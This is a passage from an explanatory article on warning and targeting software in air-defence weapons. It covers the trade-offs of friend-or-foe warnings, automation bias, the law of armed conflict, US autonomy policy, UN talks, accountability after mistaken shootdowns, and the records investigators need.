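9 × (0.30 − 0.09) ≈ 1.9

hits on whatever the crew is defending. Many officers would accept two more hits to spare eight aircraft, but not if each hit could sink a ship.

If the crew is holding fire on 1,000 contacts, 10 of them missiles and the rest friendly aircraft, a firing prompt with the same accuracy would appear for eight of the missiles and 99 of the friendly aircraft. If the crew obeys half the time, it engages four more missiles and fires at about 50 friendly aircraft. The result is so much worse because the crew had already sorted the contacts, and nearly everything it was leaving alone was harmless. The false-hostile rate would need to be closer to 0.1% for the prompt to appear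 for many more missiles than friendly aircraft.

The trade-off is less favorable in a mass attack. If 99 of the 100 contacts the crew is about to engage are missiles, the warning tool saves 0.8 friendly aircraft on average but lets about two more missiles through. Commanders might then restrict warnings to cases with the strongest evidence that a contact is friendly, such as a current encrypted IFF reply.

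An earlier warning also leaves more time for a second shot. Against the low-flying missile, a system that pauses from the tenth second to the twentieth and then fires still has about 12 seconds for a second shot after the first one arrives. If it doesn't fire until the thirtieth second, it has about four. Software should therefore check for contradictions from the moment a track appears, not only once somebody reaches for the firing key. The crew can prepare the launcher during the pause, as long as preparing and firing are separate commands.

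A warning should give one reason and one quick check, such as "Friendly symbol on another ship's screen: call them". It should show how many seconds remain and leave the decision to the crew.

A warning tool can also lead to automation bias. In the example, the tool misses two of the ten friends, and a crew that takes the absence of a warning as clearance to fire may shoot at those two with less thought than it would without the tool. The display should distinguish "checked, no conflict found" from "not enough data to check".

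### Which rules apply to decision support

The law of armed conflict applies whatever equipment a crew uses. It requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires whoever decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. In case of doubt, they must presume that a person is a civilian and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not being used for military ones. The United States has not joined the protocol, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023.

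The time available determines what is feasible. A radio call may be impossible with 39 seconds left but an obvious step with 190. The protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt, and its presumption of civilian use is harder to apply to an unidentified track than to a house or a school, because nobody yet knows what the object is normally used for. But the old Navy instruction to treat a silent contact as an enemy when time is short is hard to reconcile with that presumption if the contact could be an airliner.

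These rules protect civilians. A friendly fighter depends instead on rules of engagement and military discipline.

American forces also have a specific policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last reissued in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the earlier version, that phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon has publicly given assurance that a person is always in the loop, which is more than the directive requires.

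The directive normally requires senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon. Defensive systems can be exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they protect crewed ships, vehicles or bases against saturation attacks or attacks that leave very little time to respond. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those for testing and training.

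The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so it applies to the targeting aids inside a system such as Patriot even when a person approves each shot. It is less clear whether it applies to separate software that only advises. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

President Trump ordered changes to the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required a review every year. Oliverio still cited the 2023 version on 16 September, so the update was probably late or still unpublished.

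The memorandum also calls for AI that is "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system that fires unless stopped could meet that definition. The memorandum's sentence on commanders' accountability concerns privacy and civil liberties, not mistaken shots.

Advisory software also falls under the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets from 2021, but these carry less force. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, said they come from a memo, not a department instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Her office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the tool after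 deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage.

Congress may add binding rules. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July, an early step towards a law.

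International talks have moved more slowly. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave experts two more years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus (*UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Khaama Press, citing Reuters).

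The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Even a strict treaty on those terms would not cover a weapon whose crew approves every recommendation in two seconds, though it would cover Patriot's automatic mode unless it made an exception for defence.

| Rule | Software that only advises | Weapon that fires by itself | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binds the people who decide | Binds the people who use it | In force |
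| Directive 3000.09 | If part of a semi-autonomous weapon; otherwise unclear | Yes | In force for US forces, update ordered |
| Responsible-AI tenets | Yes | Yes | Guidance |
| ICRC recommendations | Yes | Yes | Not binding |
| UN talks | No | Yes | No agreed rules yet |

### Who is responsible, and what the records must show

Responsibility stays with people and states because software can't stand trial or be removed from command. If a person approves each shot, investigators look first at that person. If the system fires on its own within set limits, they should look at whoever wrote the limits, whoever switched them on and whoever tested the software. An honest mistake about a target is usually not a war crime, though it can still end a career or oblige a state to pay compensation.

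Blame tends to fall on the last person who could have acted. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crew had done what the Army had trained it to do and the evidence looked clear only in hindsight. Earlier decisions about software, training and the default mode had made the mistake likely, and a reprimand doesn't correct any of them. It's still reasonable to hold an officer responsible for skipping a check they had the time and training to make.

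To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a record of what the person saw, because the data in the system may be different. The Vincennes recordings had the right altitude, but the crew reported another. A useful log would contain:

- the raw sensor data, with the condition of each source at the time
- the version of the software, its mode, and the limits and thresholds in force
- every label and confidence figure, with the evidence behind it
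- what each screen displayed, including warnings and how long they stayed visible
- each operator's actions and the voice circuits
- labels received from other units, and later corrections to them

All of this needs a common clock that doesn't depend on GPS alone. The recorder's clock on flight 8243 jumped by more than four minutes, and an error that large would make it impossible to tell whether a warning came before or after a launch.

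Engineers should be able to feed the recorded data into the same version of the software and get the same recommendation. They can then remove one input, such as the lack of an IFF reply, and see whether the label changes. Chapa warned the hearing that such reconstruction can be difficult with complex statistical systems, which is a good reason to require it before buying one.

Exercise logs can also show whether operators are really checking recommendations, before a mistake kills anyone. If operators approve 400 recommendations in an exercise, spend two seconds on each and reject none, they are probably not checking much. The evidence is stronger if 20 of those recommendations were based on false tracks planted by the instructors.

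Commanders should keep the same records for shots a crew decided against as for shots that hit real missiles, so investigators can learn how often a warning delayed a necessary shot.

Records are useful only if somebody has the staff and money to study them. Oliverio reported that in May 2026 the inspector general found that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, funding for its data platform had ended, and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians.
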